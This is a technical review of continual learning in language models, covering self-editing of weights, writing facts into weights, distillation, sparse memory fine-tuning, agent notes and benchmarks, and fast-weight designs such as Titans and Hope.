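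The last row of the table suggests that the task was too easy to test credit assignment over long periods, since looking back a single step worked as well as keeping 4 connections. *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (Shalev-Merin, 2026) supports this interpretation. Shalev-Merin dropped the passed-on sensitivities completely and, with Adam and carefully chosen step sizes, matched the full method on similar prediction tasks and on brain recordings that drifted between sessions. At 1,024 units, this used about a thousandth of the memory. Shalev-Merin did not test tasks that depend on information from much earlier, so the results show only that some online adaptation doesn't need long-range credit assignment.

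When a language model learns from Friday's complaint, it is simpler for the operator to save Monday's conversation as text, which takes a few kilobytes, and run it through the model again. Real-time methods are more useful for a robot whose cameras and sensors produce too much data to keep.

### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, two groups reported that a language model can improve its own weights without computing gradients. Researchers had already used a stronger model to edit the weights of a weaker one. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues report that changing 0.016% of the weights in a model with 0.8 billion raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%.

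In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit itself. They gave it its graded answers to 256 practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and change its weights but not compute gradients. It could run code up to 200 times and make up to 20 requests to run itself, for example to compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the main experiment, each request could produce up to 128 answers. Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model could then keep or discard it.

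The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues tested the three edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each problem. The unedited model got 57.2% right.

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large change to a timing setting in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 points |
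| 2 | Change along one direction in a late layer | +6.6 points | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Small change to the same timing setting in 48 layers | +2.5 points | +6.6 points |

The gain in session 1 was too small to distinguish from chance, but the other two were clearly real. They came mainly from the model finishing more of its answers, and there is no sign that it learned any new mathematics. The original model ran out of tokens in 33.6% of its answers, though it was stuck repeating itself in only 5.6%. The edit from session 8 reduced unfinished answers to 26.1%, a drop slightly larger than the gain in accuracy. According to the model's explanation, the edit makes certain layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

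The procedure does not guarantee that accuracy will only rise, as Fan and colleagues emphasise it did over the eight sessions. Every session started again from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so accuracy would have fallen if the sessions had run in the opposite order. The check compared new edits with the original model rather than the version in use, and session 2 scored well above session 8 on it.

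The model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. When the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong random noise, it solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit, and nine in ten of the programs it wrote for editing itself produced errors. The 4-billion-weight model kept adding changes even though its edited version failed every test problem, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but they report only one complete session per task for each smaller model,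 and the largest model also withdrew its edit in its first session.

Self-editing saves memory but not computation. At 2 bytes each, 27 billion weights take up 54 GB, while training them with Adam would take 432 GB. A self-editing session can therefore run on a single processor, and took about three hours. The 15 requests in session 8 could have generated up to 7.9 million tokens. Generating that many would take as many operations as gradient steps on about 26,000 corrections of 100 tokens each.

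In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the changes accumulate. In each round, eight sessions with Qwen3.8-27B each produced an edit, and the software added the best one to the weights if it improved accuracy on 500 hidden problems. The edited model then wrote the next round of edits. After five rounds, accuracy on a separate test had risen from 76.3% to 77.75%, though the last round produced no improvement. This gain may be partly or entirely due to chance, because Zhang and Li give no margin of error, and the margin in Fan and colleagues' test was about 1.5 points with twice as many answers per problem. Each round needed about 20,000 answers, and the experiment used eight processors.

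Neither system learns online, since each model works on a large set of graded problems for hours and can return to any of them. Fan and colleagues' system is closer to occasional retraining without gradients, while Zhang and Li's is closer to continual learning because it draws new problems each round and keeps its earlier edits. Neither paper tests whether the improved models lost other abilities. A deployed model could perhaps collect its failures during the day and edit itself at night, if someone could grade its answers.

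The clerk's correction would also require a much more precise edit than making a model finish its answers more often. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models can read and edit weights, found that these models still can't reliably fix a specific fault in a large language model without severe damage elsewhere. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* adds that a successful edit may come from trying many changes rather than from understanding the weights. Trying many changes works when each can be tested on hundreds of problems, but the clerk has supplied only one.

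## Why facts written into weights are hard to use and to keep

A few gradient steps could teach the assistant to repeat the clerk's one-sentence correction, but using it is harder. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can reason with a fact it has just learned, and whether it still can after learning others.

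### Reciting a fact and using it

One of the facts is that Zorvathine, an invented metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, so the model could not have already learned or inferred them. Other language models wrote the facts, the training examples and five types of test question, and graded the answers.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
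| Recall | How does Zorvathine change between solid and liquid? | It turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does cooling below −10 °C do to Zorvathine? | It makes the metal melt |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into liquid? | By cooling it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Unlike ordinary metals, how does Zorvathine respond to cooling? | It melts |

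Under strict grading, an answer passes only if it gives the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also passes answers that state the fact without drawing the conclusion. For example, the answer "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" to the flask question passes only under lenient grading. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model can recite a fact but not use it.

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in two ways. One repeated the same statement in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a concrete situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule. After training on a single fact, the gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples.

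Increasing repetition from 24 to 192 training steps kept recall high but didn't consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Variety helped, even when the examples didn't spell out what followed from the fact. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase examples reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so varied examples don't work merely by giving away the answers to the test.

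### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues then wrote twenty facts, one at a time, into a model with 4 billion weights. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the weights. At the end, they asked about the first nineteen facts, using every type of question except the counterfactual, and graded the answers strictly.

They also tried distillation. The teacher was the model before each update, with the fact in its prompt. The student was a copy without the fact in its prompt, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Either the teacher or the student generated the training text. They measured the mismatch with the KL divergence, weighted by either the teacher's probabilities (forward) or the student's (reverse).

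| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's text, forward | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's text, forward | 27% |
| Distillation on the student's text, reverse | 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of facts, repeated statements scored 2.9% and varied examples 36.8%. Varied examples are better, but a bank could not rely on an assistant that fails more than half the questions about the last nineteen things it learned. Writing twenty facts with varied examples also lowered the model's average score on a short test of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%, nearly one point per fact.

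### Later facts decide what survives

To find out where the loss comes from, O'Neill and colleagues varied how they wrote the original fact and the ten later facts. They repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact after they had written all ten later facts.

| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
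| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training data for the later facts made a difference of almost 38 points, while the training data for the original fact made no clear difference. Training the model carefully on the clerk's correction would therefore not protect that correction if the next ten corrections were trained poorly.

The size of the updates may explain part of this. Training on repeated statements moved the weights further than training on the same number of varied examples, presumably because similar gradients add up. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for update size, so variety itself may protect earlier facts less than the table suggests.

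O-LoRA's penalty, which pushes the adapters toward right angles to one another, barely helped. Accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The adapters had little overlap to remove. On a scale from 0 (right angles) to 1 (identical directions), their average overlap was 0.0076 without the penalty, close to the value of about 0.006 expected for randomly chosen adapters of this size. The penalty reduced it to 0.0029.

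Some facts left a trace after the model seemed to have forgotten them. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before training. A median of 69% of the initial increase in log-probability remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, when asked about Zorvathine, the model might describe the invented animal or law it had learned most recently.

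O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model still stored these facts but had lost access to them. The evidence is indirect, because they did not show that the correct answers could be recovered from the weights. Some of the remaining increase could also come from the model adapting to sentences of this kind.

### The reversal curse

One sentence teaches a model so little partly because the model improves only at the predictions it makes during training. Training on "Zorvathine is the metal that melts when cooled" gives it practice at predicting the description after the name. It gets no practice at predicting the name after the description, which it needs to do to answer "Which metal melts when cooled?"

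Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, demonstrated the problem by training GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. When the sentences put the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept the same order. The models did not have this problem when the sentence was in their prompt. GPT-4 also seemed to have the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

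Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure mathematically for a one-layer network. A simplified version has two people, Alice and her husband Bob, and a table of four weights that link each name as input to each name as output. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a weight of 1 from Alice to Bob. It does not determine the weight x from Bob to Alice. Among all the tables that fit the data, gradient descent in this kind of network favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. If the other two weights are zero, that norm is

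1 + |x|

which is smallest at x = 0, so the network learns nothing about Bob's wife.

Ma and colleagues add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information, but they require a weight of 1 from each name to itself. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is now

√(5 − 2x + x²)

which is smallest at x = 1. The reverse link appears although no sentence states it. In a pretrained model with a billion weights, this trick raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to as much as 50%.

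Other remedies seem to teach the reverse as a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose to 86.4% in one type of model and 45.0% in another, but it fell to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. A fact and its reverse still produced very different activity inside the models, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from pairs of different facts. The tests could have missed a more complicated connection, but they give little evidence that the model stores one fact it can use in both directions.

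### The same facts in the prompt

Models use information much more flexibly when it is in their prompt than when it is stored in their weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. On the celebrity reversals, the model was almost perfect with the facts in its prompt and scored near zero after fine-tuning. It was also much better at drawing conclusions from pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", when they were in its prompt.

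Fine-tuning did better when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense names. The fine-tuned model reversed some of these facts at above-chance rates. Related facts may have helped. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles, learning that eagles have wings gives it more evidence that an eagle is a bird. But when training revealed only which larger category something belonged to, the model had difficulty inferring its other properties, even with all the training facts in the prompt. A model would have the same difficulty at first with a bank's new type of account, if it knew only that it was an account.

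*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that a separate memory of past experiences could restore some of this flexibility. Lampinen and colleagues instead use the prompt to improve the training data. A model with the facts in its prompt rephrases and reverses each sentence, then draws inferences that connect each document to the others. Fine-tuning on these additions closed much of the gap, and in many tests it did better than leaving the original facts in the prompt.

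This requires extra computation. If each of O'Neill and colleagues' 24 examples had 100 tokens, writing them and training an adapter on them once would take about as much computation as generating 7,200 tokens. That is a reasonable amount for an important correction, but it is many times what one gradient step on the clerk's message would take.

### Learning to write training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train a model to write better material for itself. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

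1. The model reads a passage and writes five alternative lists of its implications.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains an adapter on it.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the list that produced the best score, so that it writes more lists like it.

They ran two rounds of this on Qwen2.5-7B, each with 50 passages, and then tested the model on new ones.

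| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own implications, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own implications, after SEAL | 47.0% |
| Its own rewrites of the passage, before SEAL | 49.4% |
| Its own rewrites of the passage, after SEAL | 55.6% |

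Training on the passage alone barely helped. Prompting the model to rewrite the passage in several ways helped more than two rounds of SEAL on implications, so a better prompt can provide much of the benefit. Applying SEAL to the rewrites still added 6 points.

Each round took 750 separate fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two processors. These rounds only need to be run once, but every new passage still needs its own generated text and fine-tuning. SEAL does not prevent forgetting either. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the same model on a series of passages, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined.

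### Learning from a copy that sees the information

Distillation trains on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than a written answer alone. In the standard recipe, as *RoDeL* (2026) describes it, a model answers many generated questions about a document in its prompt, and then an adapter learns to reproduce those answers without the document.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student write the answers instead, with no help. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, has the relevant article and a correct answer in its prompt, and computes probabilities for every token of the student's answer. A gradient step then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's text stays close to what the model would already write, which should reduce forgetting.

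They tested this with about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. One indirect question was which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
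| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights but beat it by 7 points in one with 14 billion.

These results seem to conflict with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on varied examples beat every form of distillation. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) gives two reasons why learning from the student's own text can work badly for new facts.

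The first is reverse KL. If the student gives the right token probability p and the teacher gives it q, a gradient step pushes up the token's score in proportion to

- q − p with forward KL
- p × (ln(q/p) + D) with reverse KL

where D is the current reverse divergence. Suppose the only possible answers are 500 and 800, and the teacher gives 800 a probability of 99%. If the student gives it 1%, the push is 0.98 with forward KL and 0.09 with reverse KL. If the student gives it one in a million, forward KL still pushes with 0.99, but reverse KL with only 0.00002. Reverse KL therefore teaches least about exactly the facts that are new to the model.

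The second reason is that one wrong token spoils the practice that follows. If a new telephone number begins with 4 and the student writes 8, the teacher's corrections to the remaining digits apply to a number that begins with 8. The student can't practise the second digit after the correct first digit until it gets the first one right. In Cho and colleagues' tests with random codes, learning from the student's own text collapsed when answers were longer than a few dozen tokens, even with forward KL.

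Their remedy intervenes mainly where the teacher and student disagree. At each token it computes

g = 1 − e^(−κ/0.3)

where κ is the forward divergence. At κ = 0.01, g is about 0.03, and the student continues almost undisturbed. At κ = 3, g is nearly 1, so the next token comes from the teacher and training uses forward KL. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model and questions about research papers, this gave a score of 0.56, where 1 means that the answers match the reference answers word for word. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers scored 0.49, and standard distillation on the student's text scored 0.39. With the paper in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.76. Each paper required 600 to 1,300 generated questions and ten passes through them.

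Shenfeld and colleagues probably avoided much of the problem by using forward KL and by showing the teacher a correct answer to each question. When the teacher saw only the article, accuracy on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the best method for learning a fact may not be the best for keeping earlier ones. In the twenty-fact experiment, reverse KL preserved slightly more of the earlier facts than forward KL did.

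*MixSD* (2026) builds each training answer from two versions of the original model, one given the fact and one not. The answer contains the fact but otherwise stays close to the model's usual wording. All these methods still need many exposures to each fact. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) trained a model for 200 passes on groups of eight invented facts.

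### Changing only a few memory slots

Better training data do not determine which weights change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory with a million slots replaces part of one layer. Each token reads from only 128 of these slots. To learn a fact, the method does the following:

1. It fills a batch with 64 paraphrases of the fact.
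2. It counts how often the batch reads from each slot.
3. It scores each slot by its share of those reads multiplied by ln(1,001/(n + 1)), where n is the number of batches, out of 1,000 batches of general text, that also use the slot.
4. It updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves every other weight unchanged.

A slot that all 1,000 general batches use scores zero, because ln(1) = 0. A slot that only nine of them use has its share multiplied by 4.6. The method thus protects general knowledge without a boundary between tasks. It could also allow corrections, since few general texts would use the slots that hold one bank's withdrawal limit. Lin and colleagues did not test facts that change, however.

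In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on unrelated questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well. Part of the sparse method's advantage came from using plain gradient steps instead of Adam, but it still forgot less when all the methods used Adam.

The original method needs a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning severely damaged mathematical reasoning. Lin and colleagues mainly tested whether the model could answer direct questions about the new facts, so their results don't show whether it could also work out what would happen to a Zorvathine flask.

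### The missing teacher

In all these experiments, the researchers decide what the model should learn. O'Neill and colleagues supply facts, Cho and colleagues supply documents, and Shenfeld and colleagues supply correct answers. SEAL needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on. The clerk, by contrast, supplies one message, which may be wrong.

Distillation can work without an answer key, but it cannot check whether the clerk is right. The clerk may have misread a memo, or the new limit may apply only to premium accounts. A copy that sees the message will probably still say 800, and the student will learn to say it too. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt. Those questions would test whether the model had learned the passage, but not whether the passage was true. Shenfeld and colleagues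 leave learning from unreliable examples and user conversations to future work.

The student can also learn unwanted things from the teacher. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' students began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training fixed this, but a mistaken assumption picked up from a clerk would be harder to notice.

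A model that learns from a stream of conversations also has no clear signal of what is worth keeping. Most of what customers type, such as greetings, account numbers and one-off requests, should not change the weights. Each update can damage earlier facts and general abilities, so learning something useless can do harm even if it is true. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model cannot distil every context it encounters. Users' reactions give some guidance about what to learn, but a customer may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

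The bank could wait until someone confirms the new limit and updates the policy document, but then the correction would no longer be immediate. The assistant could also read the updated document in its prompt, and models usually use facts in the prompt better than facts stored in their weights.

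## Learning through context, notes and fast weights instead

If a model uses facts best when they are in its prompt, perhaps it can learn on the job without changing its weights. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that this would be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes a few short memories, such as which language a company prefers, and these stay in its context for later tasks. It also saves detailed documentation to disk and looks things up there when necessary.

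The essay estimates how long a model could keep adding notes to its context. Suppose the model has room for a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. Around then, the developer releases a new model, which takes over the notes and compresses them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last more than a year.

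This argument depends on four claims:

1. Models learn well from what is in their context.
2. Agents can write down what they learn from experience.
3. They can find the right notes again later.
4. Reading notes costs less than training.

All of these methods can handle the clerk's correction. A note that the daily limit is now 800 euros takes about a dozen tokens. It can also record who said so, and the bank can change or delete it in seconds. Much of what an agent could learn at work is more complicated than this.

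### How much agents learn from context

An agent that does well on a series of tasks has not necessarily learned from them, since a capable model might have solved them anyway. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

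A system that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%.

Each of the six tasks has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on the task. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and some of the formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

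| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.60 |
| Notes the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notes the model writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
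| Automatic extraction and search (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. It learned most in sales forecasting and in finding free radio channels, and very little in poker, programming and analysing medical studies. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. Keeping the full history beat ACE and self-written notes, but Mem0 achieved the same gain with the same model at the same cost. The results therefore only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The models they tested came out between December 2025 and April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

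These tasks were built to reward learning, and ordinary work may offer less to learn. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compared ordinary series of tasks with series in which agents could reuse earlier solutions. On the ordinary series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents perform worse.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that solved up to 40 standard tasks in one continuous session. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about as accurate as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote much less, with up to 60% fewer output tokens, partly because they had already read the code they were working on.

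Froger and colleagues found that more context did not help on programming tasks. They raised the window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that agents could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history instead of summaries. Accuracy was then 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions for GPT-5.4, 7.1 points lower for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 points lower for DeepSeek. The essay proposes filling the window with concise notes instead of raw history. This may do less harm, but 500,000 tokens of notes is still a lot of text for a model to keep track of.

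Results were better in *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where agents got feedback after each of 100 related tasks. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, agents did better when they worked through the tasks in sequence than when they started afresh on each one. Part of the gain may come from learning the form of answer the graders accept. In healthcare, for example, the share of GPT-5.3-Codex's short answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 32% to 86%.

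*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on longer and more realistic work, in 120 series of five professional assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt at each. It is unknown how much experience contributed to this result, because the agents were not also run with their memory reset.

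### Writing experience down

Guan and colleagues also tested whether written lessons add anything to the history. Across two models and three subjects, agents scored 0.47 on average when they started afresh each time. They averaged 0.57 both when they kept their history and feedback and when they maintained a library of written skills. Written skills helped more with repeated procedures and strict output formats, while plain history was often better for open-ended questions. The weakest model, GPT-4o, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

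Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* that experience mainly saved agents time. They gave five agents a series of machine learning problems, usually allowing 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their earlier sessions were 24.0 points ahead of agents that started afresh. By the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. In a separate test, relevant written insights changed how agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve their final solutions. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences at the deadline could be chance.

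Agents can also save their mistakes and reuse them. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the saved script in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this and 86.7% with scripts that checked they had everything, though the tasks may have differed in other ways. A bad script or note can affect every later task, much as a bad weight update can, but it is easier to find and remove.

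### Finding the right note

Notes can interfere with one another too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that repaired code and saved instructions for later. An instruction that helped with one kind of task could hurt with another. When the agent retrieved only instructions from the same family of tasks, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger test with 27 task sequences, this method beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and a memory that never changed by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that never changed.

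Sorting notes by type of task works when the agent can tell which type it is facing. Finding the right note is harder when the question doesn't mention the note's subject. If a customer asks how to pay a builder 700 euros in cash tonight, the search program has to find the note about the withdrawal limit. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests whether systems can do this, update outdated beliefs and combine new facts with old ones. It reports systematic failures both in systems that retrieve notes and in systems that train on new information, so moving the facts into the weights doesn't solve the problem either.

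### When reading costs less than training

Reading a token takes a third as many operations as a gradient step on it, and learning a fact takes many such steps. By the earlier estimate, writing 24 varied examples of a correction and training an adapter on them takes as much computation as 7,200 tokens of ordinary use, which is enough to read a 100-token note 72 times. A note takes less computation when only a few conversations need the correction, but training would take less when thousands need it, if the training worked.

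Servers can avoid most of the repeated reading by storing the model's internal results for notes that don't change, but this takes a lot of memory. If each of the 80 layers in the model with 70 billion weights stores 2,048 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each, the total is about 0.33 MB per token. The essay's 500,000 tokens of memories would then take up 164 GB, more than the model's weights, while a rank-16 adapter takes up 0.55 GB. Colleagues with the same notes can share the stored results, but results for private notes must be stored separately for each colleague.

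### Training a model to use its history

*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes don't work very well yet, and attributes this to models being bad at writing and using them. It proposes training these skills directly. A model would finish a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would then use the notes on similar and dissimilar tasks. The reward would increase with the copy's performance, with a penalty for long notes.

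The essay's author had not tried this, but Froger and colleagues tested a related idea. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on groups of six tasks that followed about 100,000 tokens of earlier work. The reward for each task also depended on how well the later ones went, so the model was rewarded for leaving behind things that helped with them. On programming, which this training did not include, the model scored 6.0 points lower in continuous sessions than in fresh ones, compared with 21.9 points lower after ordinary training on the same training tasks one at a time.

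This supports the essay's view that models can be trained to use experience. The weights change only during training, before deployment, and the deployed model then learns from its history without changing them. Even after this training, the history still hurt performance on programming tasks, though less than before.

### Skills without words and a world too big to learn

Some skills may be impossible to pass on in notes. In Vitchutripop and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robot that learned to walk with a broken leg had to adjust the precise timing and force of its movements. A written description of those movements would be of little use to a controller that had not practised them.

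Language models show a milder version of this. *Learning, Fast and Slow* used an automatic search to find the best instructions for predicting the output of computer programs. These instructions raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model from 22.8% to 30.2%, while reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 41.4%. On checking claims against several Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose from 2.6% to 10.1% with instructions and to 19.7% with reinforcement learning. Better instructions may exist, but training the weights taught the model something that the instructions found by the search did not convey.

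Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton have a more general objection, which they call the big world hypothesis. The world is many times larger than any agent in it, so no agent can represent everything that matters. An agent can do better by continually adapting to its current part of the world than by looking for one fixed solution.

Suppose a model with one weight has to predict a number that is 0 for 100 examples, then 1 for the next 100, and so on. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every example. A model that removes half its error after each example is badly wrong just after a switch but recovers quickly, and its average squared error is about 0.013. Updating helps here because the model is too small to hold both states, even though the same two keep returning. A larger model wouldn't need updates if it could tell which state it was in.

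If the hypothesis is right, any model of fixed size will go out of date or miss something. But a frozen model can still adapt if its notes change, so this doesn't prove that the weights have to change. The model's ability to understand and use those notes does stay fixed, and the essay's answer is that developers release better models every few months. That would be enough for a bank whose policies change faster than the skills its staff need, but probably not for a robot that has just lost the use of a leg.

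### Titans and Hope

Some designs fall between notes and full weight updates. They contain fast weights, a part of the network that changes during use while the rest changes slowly or not at all. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two such designs, both from the same group at Google.

Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. The model turns each input into a key and a value, both lists of numbers, and the memory learns to output the value when it receives the key. In the clerk's case, the key might represent the daily limit and the value 800 euros. In plain symbols, the update is

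s ← β × s − η × g

m ← (1 − α) × m + s

Here m is the memory's weights, and g is the gradient of its squared error on the new pair. A surprising pair, which the memory predicts badly, produces a larger gradient and so changes the weights more. The running total s carries some of that gradient over to the next inputs, so the memory also stores what follows a surprising pair. The setting α controls how fast old content fades. The model computes α, β and η from the input, which it learned to do during its original training.

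Suppose the memory has one weight, which starts at 0, and should output 1 for a key of 1. Let α be 0.1, β and η both be 0.5, and the loss be half the squared error. The first time the pair appears, the gradient is −1 and the weight rises to 0.5. The second time, the gradient is only −0.5, but the carried-over surprise adds to the step, and the weight rises to 0.95.

In one version of Titans, the model searches this memory before reading each new segment of text and places the results in front of the segment, where ordinary attention can use them like any other context. The memory stays the same size however long the text is.

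Hope extends the idea to most of the network. It replaces the layers that hold most of a model's stored knowledge with a chain of blocks that change at different speeds. Each block adds up its proposed changes over a stretch of C tokens and applies them all at the end:

w ← w − η × (sum of the gradients over the last C tokens)

Over a million tokens, a block that updates every 1,000 tokens would change 1,000 times, and one that updates every 100,000 would change only ten times. Fast blocks pick up new information and slow ones are supposed to keep what lasts, an idea from theories of animal memory. Hope also learns during use how to write to its memory, whereas Titans mostly fixes this in training.

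The clearest test of Hope's retention used two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang. A model learned to translate one and then the other from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it forgot the first language after moving on to the second, so freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that it will remember what it read earlier in its context. Each additional level of memory reduced this forgetting, and with three levels the model translated nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

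Both designs also handle very long texts. After fine-tuning, Titans answered more than 90% of questions that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens, and Hope did the same with ten million. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens, while the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers also put Hope's blocks into an 8-billion-weight Llama model and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. These models are small by current standards. In a service with many users, each person would also need separate fast weights, which are expensive to serve.

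### Prompts and weights together

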